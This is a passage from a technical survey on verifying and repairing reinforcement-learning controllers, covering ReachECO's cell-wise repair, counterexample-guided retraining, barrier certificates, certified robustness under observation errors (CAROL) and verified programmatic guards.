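More recent controllers divide the state space into cells for reasons unrelated to verification. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) train controllers that compile into small logic circuits, designed to make fast decisions using very little energy. The circuits round their inputs to a finite number of levels, so each cell is a box of states with a single action. They report rewards competitive with those of ordinary deep networks on five simulated robot tasks, including controlling a humanoid.

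*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) analyses such circuits by moving boxes between cells, as BBReach does. Its method, ReachECO, changes the actions in some cells when the check fails. It also tests whether the latest set of boxes lies inside the previous one, so a proof can cover unlimited time. One task is docking a spacecraft. In a 2025 competition, no tool could verify a conventional controller for this problem from all the required starting states. Kresse and colleagues used a larger set of starting states and required the spacecraft to reach the docking point safely. Checking this took more than 850 steps. One of their three controllers passed unchanged, in about 23 minutes.

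The partition must have more than 300 million cells, judging by the number of cells the researchers changed in another docking controller and the fraction of the total that number represents. A graph of all the cells would be impractical, but the analysis evaluates the controller only in cells that the boxes enter.

This helps only while the boxes stay in a small part of the state space. In 2021, the checks for cart-pole and for a four-car platoon with seven state variables stopped at ten million cells after four to six hours. Jin and colleagues describe these properties as partially verified, but the unvisited cells could still contain a violation. Zhang named high-dimensional systems as an open problem in 2022, and Kresse and colleagues still call them the most important challenge. Nobody in this line of work has verified a humanoid controller, although the humanoid controllers also have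 cells.

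## Repairing or retraining a controller after a failed check

After a failed check, Trainify splits the failing cells and retrains the whole network, which can change the action in any cell. Other methods instead add the counterexample to the training data, turn it into a constraint on the controller's output, or change the action in a few chosen cells. The choice of method affects whether a fix makes previously safe behaviour unsafe, and whether the cycle of checking and fixing ends.

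### How one fix undoes another

Each weight of a network influences its output for many inputs, so fixing a failure at one input can cause a failure at another. Suppose a controller has a single weight w and outputs w·x. It must output at least 1 at x = 1 and at most 1.5 at x = 2. With w = 0.7 it outputs 0.7 and 1.4, so it fails at x = 1. Raising w to 1 fixes this, but the output at x = 2 is then 2, which is above the limit. Lowering w enough to fix that brings back the first failure. A program that trains only on the latest counterexample can alternate between the two failures forever. No value of w meets both requirements. A larger network could meet both, but training it on one input would still shift its output for others.

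Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, give the example of a care robot that must get to a patient's bed soon after an alarm. The robot succeeds from everywhere except the kitchen, but retraining it on runs from the kitchen may make it fail from the living room. Their algorithm, ISAR, divides the initial states into regions and runs Verisig on each. It then makes random changes to the controller's weights, with a penalty that protects the regions already proved safe. During this search, ISAR counts a failing region as repaired if a sample of its states succeeds. Verisig checks the regions again at the end.

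In the ISAR experiments, every region that passed before the repair also passed afterwards. ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for an underwater vehicle but only 23.5% for mountain car. The original controller always meets the requirement that passing regions keep passing, so at worst the repair changes nothing. *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) gives a similar guarantee for one special network architecture. It fixes a single known counterexample and keeps the controller safe on a set of previously verified states.

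### Whether the loop must end

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied termination for requirements on a network's output, without a control loop. Their procedure repeats two steps:

1. Find the input at which the network violates the requirement most.
2. Choose new weights that minimise a cost, such as the training loss, and meet the requirement at every counterexample found so far.

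Keeping the old counterexamples prevents the back-and-forth seen with the one-weight controller. If the procedure ends, the network meets the requirement for all inputs. Whether it ends depends on the network and the verifier.

In one of their examples, a model outputs θ − x, and the output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. θ starts at 0, and the repair must keep |θ| as small as possible. The worst violation is at x = 1, so the second step sets θ to 1, which completes the repair. But many verifiers stop at the first violation they find. Such a verifier might return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and in round N the value 1/2 − 1/(N + 2). Each time, the smallest θ that fixes the violations found so far is the latest x, which leaves the requirement violated for every larger x. θ never reaches 1/2, so the loop never ends, although θ = 1 would solve the problem.

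Boetius and colleagues proved that repair with worst-case counterexamples terminates for linear models and for single ReLU or sigmoid neurons, if the requirement is linear and the inputs fill a box. The worst violation is then always at one of the box's finitely many corners. They also constructed a network with unbounded inputs for which the repair loop runs forever. It is not known whether the loop always terminates in the usual case, a neural network with bounded inputs. In their experiments, repair also worked with verifiers that stop at the first violation. On larger networks this was usually faster, because finding the worst violation took more time than it saved.

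### Training a controller with its certificate

For a control loop, the requirement concerns whole runs, so a query about it may need one copy of the network per step. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, avoid this by training a second network V alongside the controller π. V assigns a number to each state. It combines a barrier certificate, which keeps runs out of the unsafe set, with a Lyapunov function, which forces them towards a goal. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, it must satisfy three conditions:

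- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state x.
- V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.

A run starts with a value of at most β, and every step outside the goal lowers the value by at least ε. The value therefore never reaches α, so the run never enters the unsafe set. If V also has a lower bound m, the value cannot fall forever, so the run reaches the goal within about (β − m)/ε steps. Probabilistic barrier certificates replace these conditions with conditions on the expected value of V.

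For example, suppose a controller halves a position x at every step. The initial states have |x| ≤ 4, the goal is |x| ≤ 1, and states with |x| ≥ 5 are unsafe. The function V(x) = |x| is a certificate with β = 4, α = 5 and ε = 0.5, because halving a number larger than 1 lowers it by more than 0.5.

The second condition compares a state with its immediate successor only, so a verifier needs just one copy of the controller and two of V. Mandal and colleagues use this in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), in which a learner proposes a candidate and a verifier tries to refute it. They first train a controller by ordinary reinforcement learning. Each round then has three steps:

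1. Train V and π together until they meet the conditions, with a small margin, at all training points.
2. Use Marabou to search for any state that violates a condition. If there is none, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, sample points near the counterexample, add them to the training data, and return to the first step with a lower learning rate.

The method also trains on points near the counterexample, because a network trained on the counterexample alone might learn an exception for that one state. The loop is not guaranteed to end, so it has a 12-hour limit.

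In the test problem, a spacecraft has to dock with another. Its speed limit is 0.2 metres per second at the dock and rises with distance. The controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and V has two of 30. Starting positions fill a square that extends *a* metres from the dock in each direction. Mandal and colleagues tried *a* = 1 to 5, with five attempts each. With standard training, V passed in only one of the 25 attempts, for the smallest square.

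They then fixed V's value in advance on the goal and the unsafe set, so the third condition always holds and the network has less to learn. With this change, all five attempts succeeded for a = 2 and two of five for a = 3, but none for a = 4 or 5.

To cover larger squares, they chained certificates. The first controller docks the spacecraft from a small square. The second only has to bring it into the region the first certificate covers, and so on outwards. With five controllers, they obtained a proof for a = 11 in 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. The last stage succeeded in all five attempts, and the average total was 7.7 hours.

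The proof that the spacecraft arrives gives no useful deadline. Mandal and colleagues use β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, so the conditions allow a run of 110 million steps even if V never falls below −10, its value in the goal region. In their simulations, controllers of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

A verifier cannot produce counterexamples without a model of the dynamics. For this case, Yu et al. (2025) monitor the running system for violations and retrain the controller and the certificate on them (*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*). They report higher safety rates on two control tasks.

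### Learned critics and shaped rewards

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, define a counterexample as an initial state from which the controller reaches an unsafe state. Adjusting the weights directly to make the run from such a state safe requires simulating it repeatedly, and the gradients can explode because the same network acts at every step. They therefore propose training a safety critic, which is used only as a training aid. This network predicts how close a run from a given state comes to violating the specification, with a negative prediction meaning a violation.

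One repair method first corrects the critic until it recognises all known counterexamples, then changes the controller until the critic rates those states as safe. If simulation shows that some of them are still unsafe, both steps repeat. Once the controller has changed, the critic no longer trains on the old controller's failures. If it forgets them, the next repair may restore the old controller, and the cycle can continue forever. Keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this loop, but the method is still not guaranteed to terminate. If it does terminate, a separate verifier proves safety, so an inaccurate critic can waste time but cannot make an unsafe controller pass.

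Boetius and Leue have not yet tested the method. Their description is also incomplete because it gives the critic only the state as input. Changing the controller would not change the critic's prediction, so the critic would also need the action or the controller's weights as input.

*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reintrainer, which uses the verifier to measure how far the controller is from meeting a property. Suppose the output must be above 0 whenever the input is positive. The verifier might prove only that the output is above −5, a gap of 5, and after more training that it is above −2, a gap of 2. The gap helps to set the penalty for violations in the next round of training. The penalty also grows with the distance between the current state and the edge of the region where the property applies.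 For properties that span several steps, Reintrainer passes part of the penalty back to earlier actions.

Yang and colleagues proved one property on each of the six tasks that Jin and colleagues had used for Trainify. In their tests, controllers from both Trainify and ordinary training satisfied the property only on the pendulum, B1 and B2. The properties for mountain car and cart-pole concern single decisions. For instance, a car moving right at high speed in the valley must not accelerate to the left. Yang and colleagues also report that Trainify's controllers for Tora leave the safe region, although Jin and colleagues had proved that their Trainify controllers stay in it for a limited number of steps. The two groups may have used different time limits or starting states. Yang and colleagues expect that shaped rewards may not be enough for more complicated properties.

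Counterexamples can also speed up learning. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026) use a verifier as an expert that corrects the controller where it fails. This reduced the number of training episodes by up to 70% on the puzzles Frozen Lake and Sokoban.

### When braking comes too late

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, changes actions cell by cell without retraining. Finding the right cells is difficult because the action that makes a crash unavoidable can come well before the crash.

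In their cruise-control task, p is the gap to the car ahead in metres, and v is the relative velocity, which is negative while the gap is closing. Every tenth of a second, the controller chooses a relative acceleration a between −100 and 100 m/s². Positive values mean braking. One step obeys

p′ = p + 0.1v + 0.005a

v′ = v + 0.1a

At full braking, a gap closing at v metres per second shrinks by another v²/200 metres before it stops closing. Suppose the gap is 13 metres and closes at 40 metres per second, so stopping takes 8 metres, and the controller keeps choosing a = 0.

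| Time | Gap | Can full braking still prevent a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 13 m | yes |
| 0.1 s | 9 m | yes, with 1 m to spare |
| 0.2 s | 5 m | no |
| 0.3 s | 1 m | no |

The cars collide at 0.325 seconds, but the action at 0.1 seconds already makes the collision unavoidable. A method that only blocks actions leading to a crash within one step would intervene at 0.3 seconds, two decisions too late.

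The losing set contains the states from which no sequence of actions can prevent a violation. In this task, while the gap is closing, these are the states with p ≤ v²/200. Most systems have no such formula, and for sufficiently general hybrid systems, no algorithm can always compute the set.

### Searching backwards

ReachECO moves boxes of states forward through the cells, as BBReach does. A step from a box B with action a counts as safe if it meets two conditions:

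- No state that the system passes through during the step is unsafe.
- No state at the end of the step is in the known part of the losing set, which at first may contain only the unsafe states.

If the controller's own action fails this test, the program records an obligation (B, h), where h, initially 1, is the number of steps for which it must find safe actions. For larger h, it looks for a safe action for B, then for each resulting box, and so on for h steps. If it finds none, it goes back to the box one step earlier and increases h by one.

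The braking example shows how this works, with single states in place of boxes and a choice of 11 accelerations, −100, −80 and so on up to 100:

1. **Gap of 1 m, h = 1.** Even full braking leads to a gap of −2.5 m, so the search fails.
2. **Gap of 5 m, h = 2.** Full braking leads to 1.5 m and then to −1 m, so the search fails again.
3. **Gap of 9 m, h = 3.** Full braking leads to 5.5, 3 and 1.5 m, so the search succeeds.

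At 9 metres, a first action of 60 also passes. Followed by full braking, it leads to gaps of 5.3, 2.4 and 0.5 metres. The gap is still closing at 14 metres per second, and the cars crash in the next step. The program may well choose 60, because it gives priority to actions close to the original one. The forward analysis then finds the new crash, and the search goes back to 9 metres with h = 4. Now 60 fails and 80 passes, with gaps of 5.4, 2.7, 1 and 0.3 metres. At that point the gap is closing at only 2 metres per second, and the car can stop in time.

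Knowing the losing set shortens this search. With the exact set, the step from 9 to 5 metres fails immediately, and the program has to look only one step ahead. An action of 60 leads to a gap of 5.3 metres at 34 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 5.78 metres, so the program rejects the action. An action of 80 leads to a gap of 5.4 metres at 32 metres per second, which is enough because stopping takes 5.12 metres.

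If the exact set of losing states is not available, ReachECO can learn parts of it. It marks a box as losing if every action it considers leads from that box only to states already marked as losing, which lets later searches stop earlier. ReachECO can therefore mark a state as losing even though an untried action would have saved it.

The forward analysis merges boxes within a cell, which can cause false alarms. If a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the step without merging. If the failure disappears, it was a false alarm, and the program stops merging in that cell at that time step. The replay in the refinement loop of Clarke and colleagues uses the same idea.

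### One action per cell

A successful search gives a constraint, which lists the boxes a run may pass through and the acceptable actions in each. Constraints from different failures can conflict, because the controller has only one action for each cell. For example, a car approaching an obstacle might have to steer left from one part of a cell and right from another.

ReachECO gives all the constraints to a solver. For each cell q and each allowed action a, a variable w(q, a) is 1 if the repaired controller takes a in q, and 0 otherwise. The variables for each cell must add up to 1. The solver must also choose an acceptable action for every box that the chosen actions lead to. It looks for a solution close to the original controller. If there is no solution, ReachECO moves conflicting constraints one step back in time, where another action may avoid the conflict. It reports "unknown" only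 if it fails at the initial states.

The repaired controller is

π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x)·Δ_q

where π₀ is the original controller, Δ_q is the correction for a repaired cell q, and g_q(x) is 1 if x lies in q and 0 otherwise. Outside the repaired cells, the output is exactly the same as before.

This is easy to build for the differentiable weightless controllers of Kresse and Lampert, which replace the weighted sums of an ordinary network with small tables. They compute an action in four stages:

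1. Compare each measurement with a series of thresholds. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 metres, a gap of 24 metres becomes the bits 1, 1, 0.
2. Pass the bits through layers of lookup tables. Each table reads six bits and returns one, so it stores 64 entries.
3. Count the ones among the final bits assigned to each action.
4. Look up the action that belongs to this count.

Tables of bits have no gradients, so training estimates how the output would respond to changes in the input bits and the table entries. The threshold bits already identify the cell. For example, a gap is between 20 and 30 metres exactly when the second bit is 1 and the third is 0. The patch checks these bits and adds its correction to the count in the third stage. It runs alongside the original circuit and causes no delay.

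This type of controller can perform somewhat worse than an ordinary network. On one of Kresse and Lampert's five robot tasks, which uses a running robot called HalfCheetah, the circuits had a median score of 7,500, compared with 11,500 for ordinary networks.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about ReachECO, the first of which is soundness. If the program returns a controller for H steps, no run from the initial set enters the unsafe set during those steps, including the time between decisions. If the forward analysis ends with an invariant, the guarantee holds forever. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee covers each run only until that run reaches the goal. The theorem assumes that the computed boxes contain all real successors and that the program recomputes every step that a repair may have affected.

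The second theorem is that the program terminates if there are finitely many initial boxes, cells, actions and time steps, and if the solver always finds a joint solution when one exists. Under these conditions there are only finitely many possible controllers, and each failure adds a constraint that the current controller violates. The program may later drop some constraints, but never those that start from an initial state, and the proof shows that it cannot cycle forever. Boetius and colleagues could not give this guarantee for neural networks, but it gives little information about running time. One of the experiments has 40,000 cells with up to nine choices each, so the number of possible controllers has more than 38,000 digits.

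The third theorem is relative completeness. Suppose some controller with the same cells and actions passes the check for all time steps, without merging, and avoids every state in the program's final losing set. A controller that is safe but fails the check because the boxes are too coarse does not meet this condition. If such a controller exists and the program tries every action in its searches, the program will return a safe controller. Trying every action is rarely practical, so a corollary covers restricted searches, provided they include the actions the assumed controller would take.

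### Repairs in three tasks

For cruise control, Kresse and colleagues repaired five controllers and proved all of them safe for unlimited time. The average time for verification and repair, with starting gaps of up to 30 metres, depended on what the program knew:

| Knowledge of the losing set | Time |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe set, no learning | 163 s |
| Learned during the repair | 29 s |
| Part of the set computed beforehand | 11 s |
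| Learned during the repair, trying only full braking | 5 s |
| Exact set | 3 s |

Repair with the exact set also raised the mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861. The controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs before the repair and in none afterwards. Each crash reduced the reward by 2,000 points.

Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with other ways of repairing a controller for gaps of up to 100 metres, with actions ranging from −1 to 1.

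| Method | Losing set given | Proved safe | Time | Outputs changed | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning the circuit controller | yes | yes | 25 s | 97% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning a ReLU network | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 48% | 0.036 |
| Local patches for a ReLU network | yes | not checked | 88 s | 1% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | no | yes | 19 s | 13% | 0.057 |
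| Fine-tuning a ReLU network with a safety reward | no | no | 47 s | 41% | 0.151 |

The first two fine-tuning methods trained on the failures and 100,000 safe examples of the original behaviour. Even so, fine-tuning changed nearly all of the circuit controller's outputs. Both methods ended with a proof despite the lack of a termination guarantee. Kresse and colleagues write that ReachECO changes behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning. This is true of the share of outputs changed, but the mean change for the ReLU network was equally small. That network also started out safer than most of the circuit controllers.

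The brakes in this task are unrealistically strong. A relative acceleration of 100 m/s² is about ten times gravity and stops a closing speed of 40 m/s in four steps. At a more realistic 8 m/s², stopping would take 50 steps, so the fatal action could come much earlier. Even with the strong brakes, starting gaps of up to 100 metres required searches at least 11 steps deep. Trying all 11 actions at that depth was infeasible unless the program had the exact losing set. Trying only full braking worked, but someone must know that full braking is always the safest action.

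In Car2D, a car has to steer around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a collision, but the forward analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 of the 40,000 cells, and the repaired controller passed. The whole process took 42 seconds, with searches up to three steps deep. The simulated runs hardly ever entered some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the repair removed a rare real danger or only a false alarm caused by coarse boxes.

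Docking2D is the spacecraft problem that Mandal and colleagues used, but with starting positions much farther from the dock, between 70 and 120 metres away in each coordinate. One of the three controllers passed unchanged, and another needed only five changed cells. The third, the least safe, broke the speed limit in 24% of simulated runs from the initial set, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, fewer than one in 100,000. Repairing and verifying this controller took about 65 minutes, compared with 5.7 hours for Mandal and colleagues, but their time includes training, and their starting positions surround the dock on all sides. ReachECO also used a simple backup controller, which steers towards the dock at 0.15 metres per second, to propose the replacement actions.

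A patch that changes few cells can still need a large circuit. The circuit for those 3,309 cells needs about 6,400 lookup tables, almost as many as the 6,900 in the controller itself. A simpler approach would patch every safe cell from which one step can lead to a violation, whether or not a run ever reaches that cell. Kresse and colleagues estimate that this would take at least 120,000 tables.

The three systems have only two or four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues wrote separate code for each to compute the boxes. The exact patches also require a controller that has cells. For the ReLU network, the local patches changed the fewest outputs of all the methods, but the verifier did not support the patched network's architecture, so Kresse and colleagues could not check whether the repair had worked.

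## Training against a worst case computed by abstract interpretation

ReachECO and the other repair methods respond to particular failures, whereas Reintrainer sets a penalty according to how far a proof was from succeeding. Other methods calculate how this distance changes with each of the controller's parameters, so that training can reduce it directly. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) note in *C3* that earlier verifiers for learned internet congestion controllers gave only pass-or-fail feedback, which cannot guide training. They put an abstract interpreter into the training loop and reward controllers for good worst-case bounds.

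### One update

Suppose a controller with a single weight k takes the action a = −kx in state x, and the next state is x′ = x + a. The initial states range from 1 to 2, and x′ must not exceed 1.2. With k = 0.5, interval arithmetic gives actions between −1 and −0.5. Adding the two intervals gives next states between 0 and 1.5, so the computed set extends 0.3 into the unsafe region.

The upper end of the set is the largest state plus the largest action, 2 − k. The violation is therefore

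L(k) = max(0, 2 − k − 1.2) = max(0, 0.8 − k)

At k = 0.5 its slope is −1. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4 changes k to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The upper end is now 1.1 and the violation is zero, which proves the property for all initial states at once.

The original controller was already safe, because its real next state is 0.5x, which is at most 1. The bound of 1.5 came from combining the state 2 with the action for the state 1. Training against such a bound reduces both real violations and approximation errors, and it can change a safe controller just to make it provable.

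Loose bounds can also make the task impossible. Suppose x′ must also be at least −0.5. The computed lower end is 1 − 2k, so proving this requires k ≤ 0.75, while proving the upper limit requires k ≥ 0.8. No k satisfies both conditions, although every k between 0.4 and 1.25 is safe.

The same calculation works for a neural network. Each bound consists of sums, products and maxima, which standard training software can differentiate. The measure can be a reward instead of a violation. The program then adds up the lowest reward that each step allows, and training tries to raise the total.

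### A lower bound on reward under attack

Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) train controllers this way with CAROL, a method presented in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*. They assume an adversary that can change each observed value by up to ε at every step. The adversary does not alter the real state, but the controller acts on the false reading. The controller must not lose more than a chosen amount Δ of expected reward under any such adversary.

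Abstract interpretation needs equations for the environment, and a physics simulator does not supply them in a usable form. CAROL therefore trains a second network to predict the next state and the reward. The prediction is a normal distribution whose mean depends on the state and action, while its spread does not. CAROL then computes a bound as follows:

1. Draw a starting state at random.
2. Form the box of all observations that the adversary could produce from the current states.
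3. Push this box through the policy to get a box of actions.
4. Push the states and actions through the learned model, add one random draw of the noise, and widen the result by the model error ε_E.
5. Add the lowest possible reward to the total, and return to the second step until the time limit T.

The final bound is the average total over N such abstract rollouts.

In an example by Yang and colleagues, the state starts at 1, the policy outputs whatever it observes, and the next state is the state plus the action plus noise with mean zero. The reward in each step is the state plus the action. Without an attack, the expected reward over two steps is 6. With observation errors of up to 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the first reward between 1.5 and 2.5. Without the noise, the second state lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second action between 1 and 3, so the second reward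 is at least 2.5. The certified lower bound on the total reward is 1.5 + 2.5 = 4. An adversary that always subtracts 0.5 from the observation reduces the expected reward to exactly 4, so the bound is tight here.

The training penalty is the reward without an attack minus the certified bound, which would be 2 in this example. A multiplier λ sets its weight relative to the ordinary training objective. CAROL raises λ while the penalty exceeds Δ and lowers it otherwise. It starts with tiny observation errors and gradually increases them. It uses plain interval bounds during training. For the final evaluation it uses CROWN, which computes tighter linear bounds but requires more computation.

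### Which part is worst-case

CAROL's guarantee treats the sources of variation differently:

| Source of variation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Observation errors | worst case over every allowed error at every step |
| Starting state | average over a random sample |
| Noise in the environment and the policy | average over a random sample |
| Error of the learned model | worst case up to ε_E, with a probability of at most δ_E per step that the error is larger |

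The main theorem combines these. Let R be the true expected reward under the strongest allowed adversary, R̂ the computed average and V the variance of the bounds across rollouts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂ − √(V/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ)·C

The first deduction accounts for sampling error. With 25 rollouts, as in the experiments, and 95% confidence, it is about 0.9 standard deviations. The second accounts for model errors larger than ε_E. The experiments use δ_E = 0.1, so the chance of at least one such error over ten steps can be as high as 65%. When such an error occurs, C limits how much the bound can overstate the reward. The published certified values are R̂ divided by the number of steps, so they include the widening by ε_E but neither deduction.

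The published formula for C also gives too small a value. In it, an error grows by at most a factor of L_E·L_π per step, where L_E and L_π limit how strongly the model and the policy amplify differences in their inputs. For a policy that always takes the same action, L_π is 0, so the formula gives an early error no effect on later states. But if the model doubles the state at every step, the error doubles too. The factor should be L_E·(1 + L_π), which makes C grow much faster with the number of steps.

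The theorem also requires the limit on model error to hold for every state and action, but Yang and colleagues measured the error on recorded data. The certificate averages over starting states, so it can hide failures that start in a few of them, as the average reward did in mountain car.

### Four simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. They compared it with MBPO, the model-based algorithm on which it builds, and with SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which train a policy to resist observation errors in single steps. To compare certified rewards fairly, they trained five more environment models, separate from any policy's own. CAROL's certified rewards were consistently the highest.

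The policies trained against attacks of up to 0.05 or 0.075, but these certificates cover only attacks of up to 1/255, about 0.004. The certified horizons are also short. CAROL gave no good bound for Ant at 10 steps or for HalfCheetah at 20, while an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The training penalty covers only one step ahead.

For the full attack size, the evidence comes from simulation. An attack that tries to change the action as much as possible gave these average rewards:

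| Robot | Attack size | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2,874 | 3,214 | 3,100 | 3,201 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 406 | 5,327 | 4,479 | 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.075 | 2,315 | 3,232 | 3,410 | 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,617 | 4,444 | 3,023 | 3,774 |

CAROL is clearly more robust than MBPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, but its lead over SA-PPO on Ant is well within the variation between episodes. On HalfCheetah without an attack, CAROL's reward was 5,822, compared with 7,706 for MBPO, so the added robustness reduced the reward by about a quarter. Each training step took roughly twice as long.

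Yang and colleagues also state a theorem that training converges to a policy that passes the check. Their argument relies on a standard method for constrained optimisation, whose convergence guarantees do not generally extend to neural networks. The failures at longer horizons show that, in practice, training does not always produce a policy that passes.

### Training a program in place of a network

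A short program is much easier to verify than a network. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification* introduced Marvel, which trains such a program by minimising the violation in its abstraction. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, describe essentially the same method in full under the name VEL. One of their controllers, for an oscillator with state variables x₁ and x₂, is:

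if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0

then 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35

else 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71

VEL first trains the program by reinforcement learning. It then uses Flow*, which LinCon also uses, to compute a set of states for each time step, including the time between decisions. For a requirement A·x ≤ b, the violation is the largest value of A·x − b in the set, or zero if that value is negative. If x₁ must end at 0.05 or less and the last set extends to 0.08, the violation is 0.03. The loss is the largest violation of any requirement at any step, so a loss of zero proves that the program meets every requirement.

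Flow* does not compute gradients, so VEL estimates them. It makes two versions of the program, one with a small random change added to all the numeric parameters and one with the same change subtracted, and verifies both. The difference between the two losses shows which direction is better. Every update requires several complete verifications, so the method is practical only if each one is fast. The finished oscillator program took 1.7 seconds to verify, while two existing tools each took more than 100 seconds to verify a small neural network for the same system.

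VEL replaces the "if" with a smooth transition between the two rules to avoid sudden jumps. The proof covers this blended controller, so a version that switches sharply would need its own proof.

Wang and Zhu obtained verified programs for all 14 benchmarks. Seven passed before any training on the loss. The other seven had also performed well in simulation, but their approximation errors were too large for a proof. Training and checking these seven took between 2 and 196 seconds each. The loss may settle above zero, and then there is no proof.

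In three of the benchmarks, the proof holds for unlimited time. For the pendulum, every run that starts with an angle and angular velocity between −0.1 and 0.1 stays safe throughout the episode and ends back in that region, so the same argument applies to the next episode.

### Guarding a network with a program

Programs this simple often perform worse than networks. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) therefore keep the trained network and guard it with a verified program, often called a shield. Their method first searches for a program that imitates the network, with a large penalty for entering unsafe states. It then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate, which gives an invariant for the program.

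If the procedure finds no invariant, it halves the region of initial states around a chosen starting point and tries again. Once a proof succeeds, it picks an initial state that the invariant does not cover and repeats the search there. The result is a list of simple rules, each with its own invariant. The procedure may never end, because the regions can keep shrinking.

At run time, the guard uses the model to predict the next state under the network's action. If that state is inside the invariant, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the program acts instead, and the proof guarantees that its action keeps the system inside the invariant. As long as the model is right, the system therefore stays safe whatever action the network proposes.

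One of the 15 benchmarks is a pendulum that must stay within 23° of upright. The network alone failed in 60 of 1,000 runs. With a guard made of three linear rules, it never failed, and the guard intervened only 65 times. The guard added about 10% to the running time. The guarded network took 44 steps on average to settle, while the program alone took 59. On cart-pole, the guarded network took 681 steps and the program alone took 1,913.

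A guard can correct a poor network's unsafe actions, but it does not improve the network itself. For an oscillator with 18 state variables, the guard had to intervene more than 93,000 times and added 21% to the running time. In a platoon of eight cars, the network often output another unsafe action immediately after a correction.

The network was still useful as a teacher. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly failed to train a linear pendulum controller directly, with its actions limited to between −1 and 1. When they trained one to imitate a network instead, they quickly got a linear controller that they could verify.

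### Safe during training

A guard built after training cannot prevent accidents during it. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, use a guard from the start and improve it as the network learns. Their method, REVEL, begins with a safe program g, written by hand, and an invariant φ for it. The combined policy takes the network's action f(s) if every state it could lead to lies in φ, and g(s) otherwise. Training then repeats three steps:

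1. **Lift.** Train the network to imitate the current program.
2. **Update.** Improve the network by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the guard active.
3. **Project.** Find a new verified program that imitates the improved policy, and compute its invariant.

The program consists of linear rules for different regions. In the third step, REVEL splits a region in two and adjusts the rule in each half to resemble the network. Before each adjustment, REVEL uses abstract interpretation to prove that all coefficients within a box are safe. If the new coefficients fall outside the box, REVEL moves them back in. The verifier never has to analyse the network. In tests by Anderson and colleagues, the best available verifiers could not verify any of the benchmark networks within half an hour.

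Every policy used in training is guaranteed to be safe if the hand-built model of the environment contains every possible behaviour. On the same ten benchmarks, two algorithms without this guarantee, DDPG and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), each violated the safety property on eight. CPO is designed for safe exploration, but it averaged 9,906 violations per training run on the pendulum. REVEL's final performance matched or exceeded DDPG's on seven benchmarks. It also beat a fixed guard on four, probably because a fixed guard blocks actions that a better one would allow.

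Safety during training was expensive. Apart from two simple benchmarks, REVEL spent 87% of its time on average computing new guards.

| Method | What controls the system | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAROL | the network | the network's average reward under all allowed observation errors, with statistical deductions |
| VEL (Marvel) | a program | the program's runs from all the given initial states |
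| Zhu and colleagues | a network with a guard | the program alone and the guarded network |
| REVEL | a network with a guard | the guarded network, during and after training |

Removing the guard from either of the last two removes the proof, because neither method proves anything about the network alone.

### Tighter sets during training

Better set shapes avoid some of the errors that forced the weight to change in the one-weight example. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) uses zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. The initial states from 1 to 2 become 1.5 + 0.5β. The action is −k(1.5 + 0.5β), and adding it to the state gives (1 − k)(1.5 + 0.5β). Because both terms share β, the result is exact, and k = 0.5 passes without training.

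Their method pushes a zonotope of possible observations through the network and penalises the size of the resulting set of actions. They could verify the trained controllers for observation errors up to nine times as large as with standard training. On a navigation task, the tool CORA verified their controller in 2 seconds and a conventional one in 423 seconds. Controllers trained against a particular attack resisted that attack, but their proved worst-case reward was no better than with standard training.

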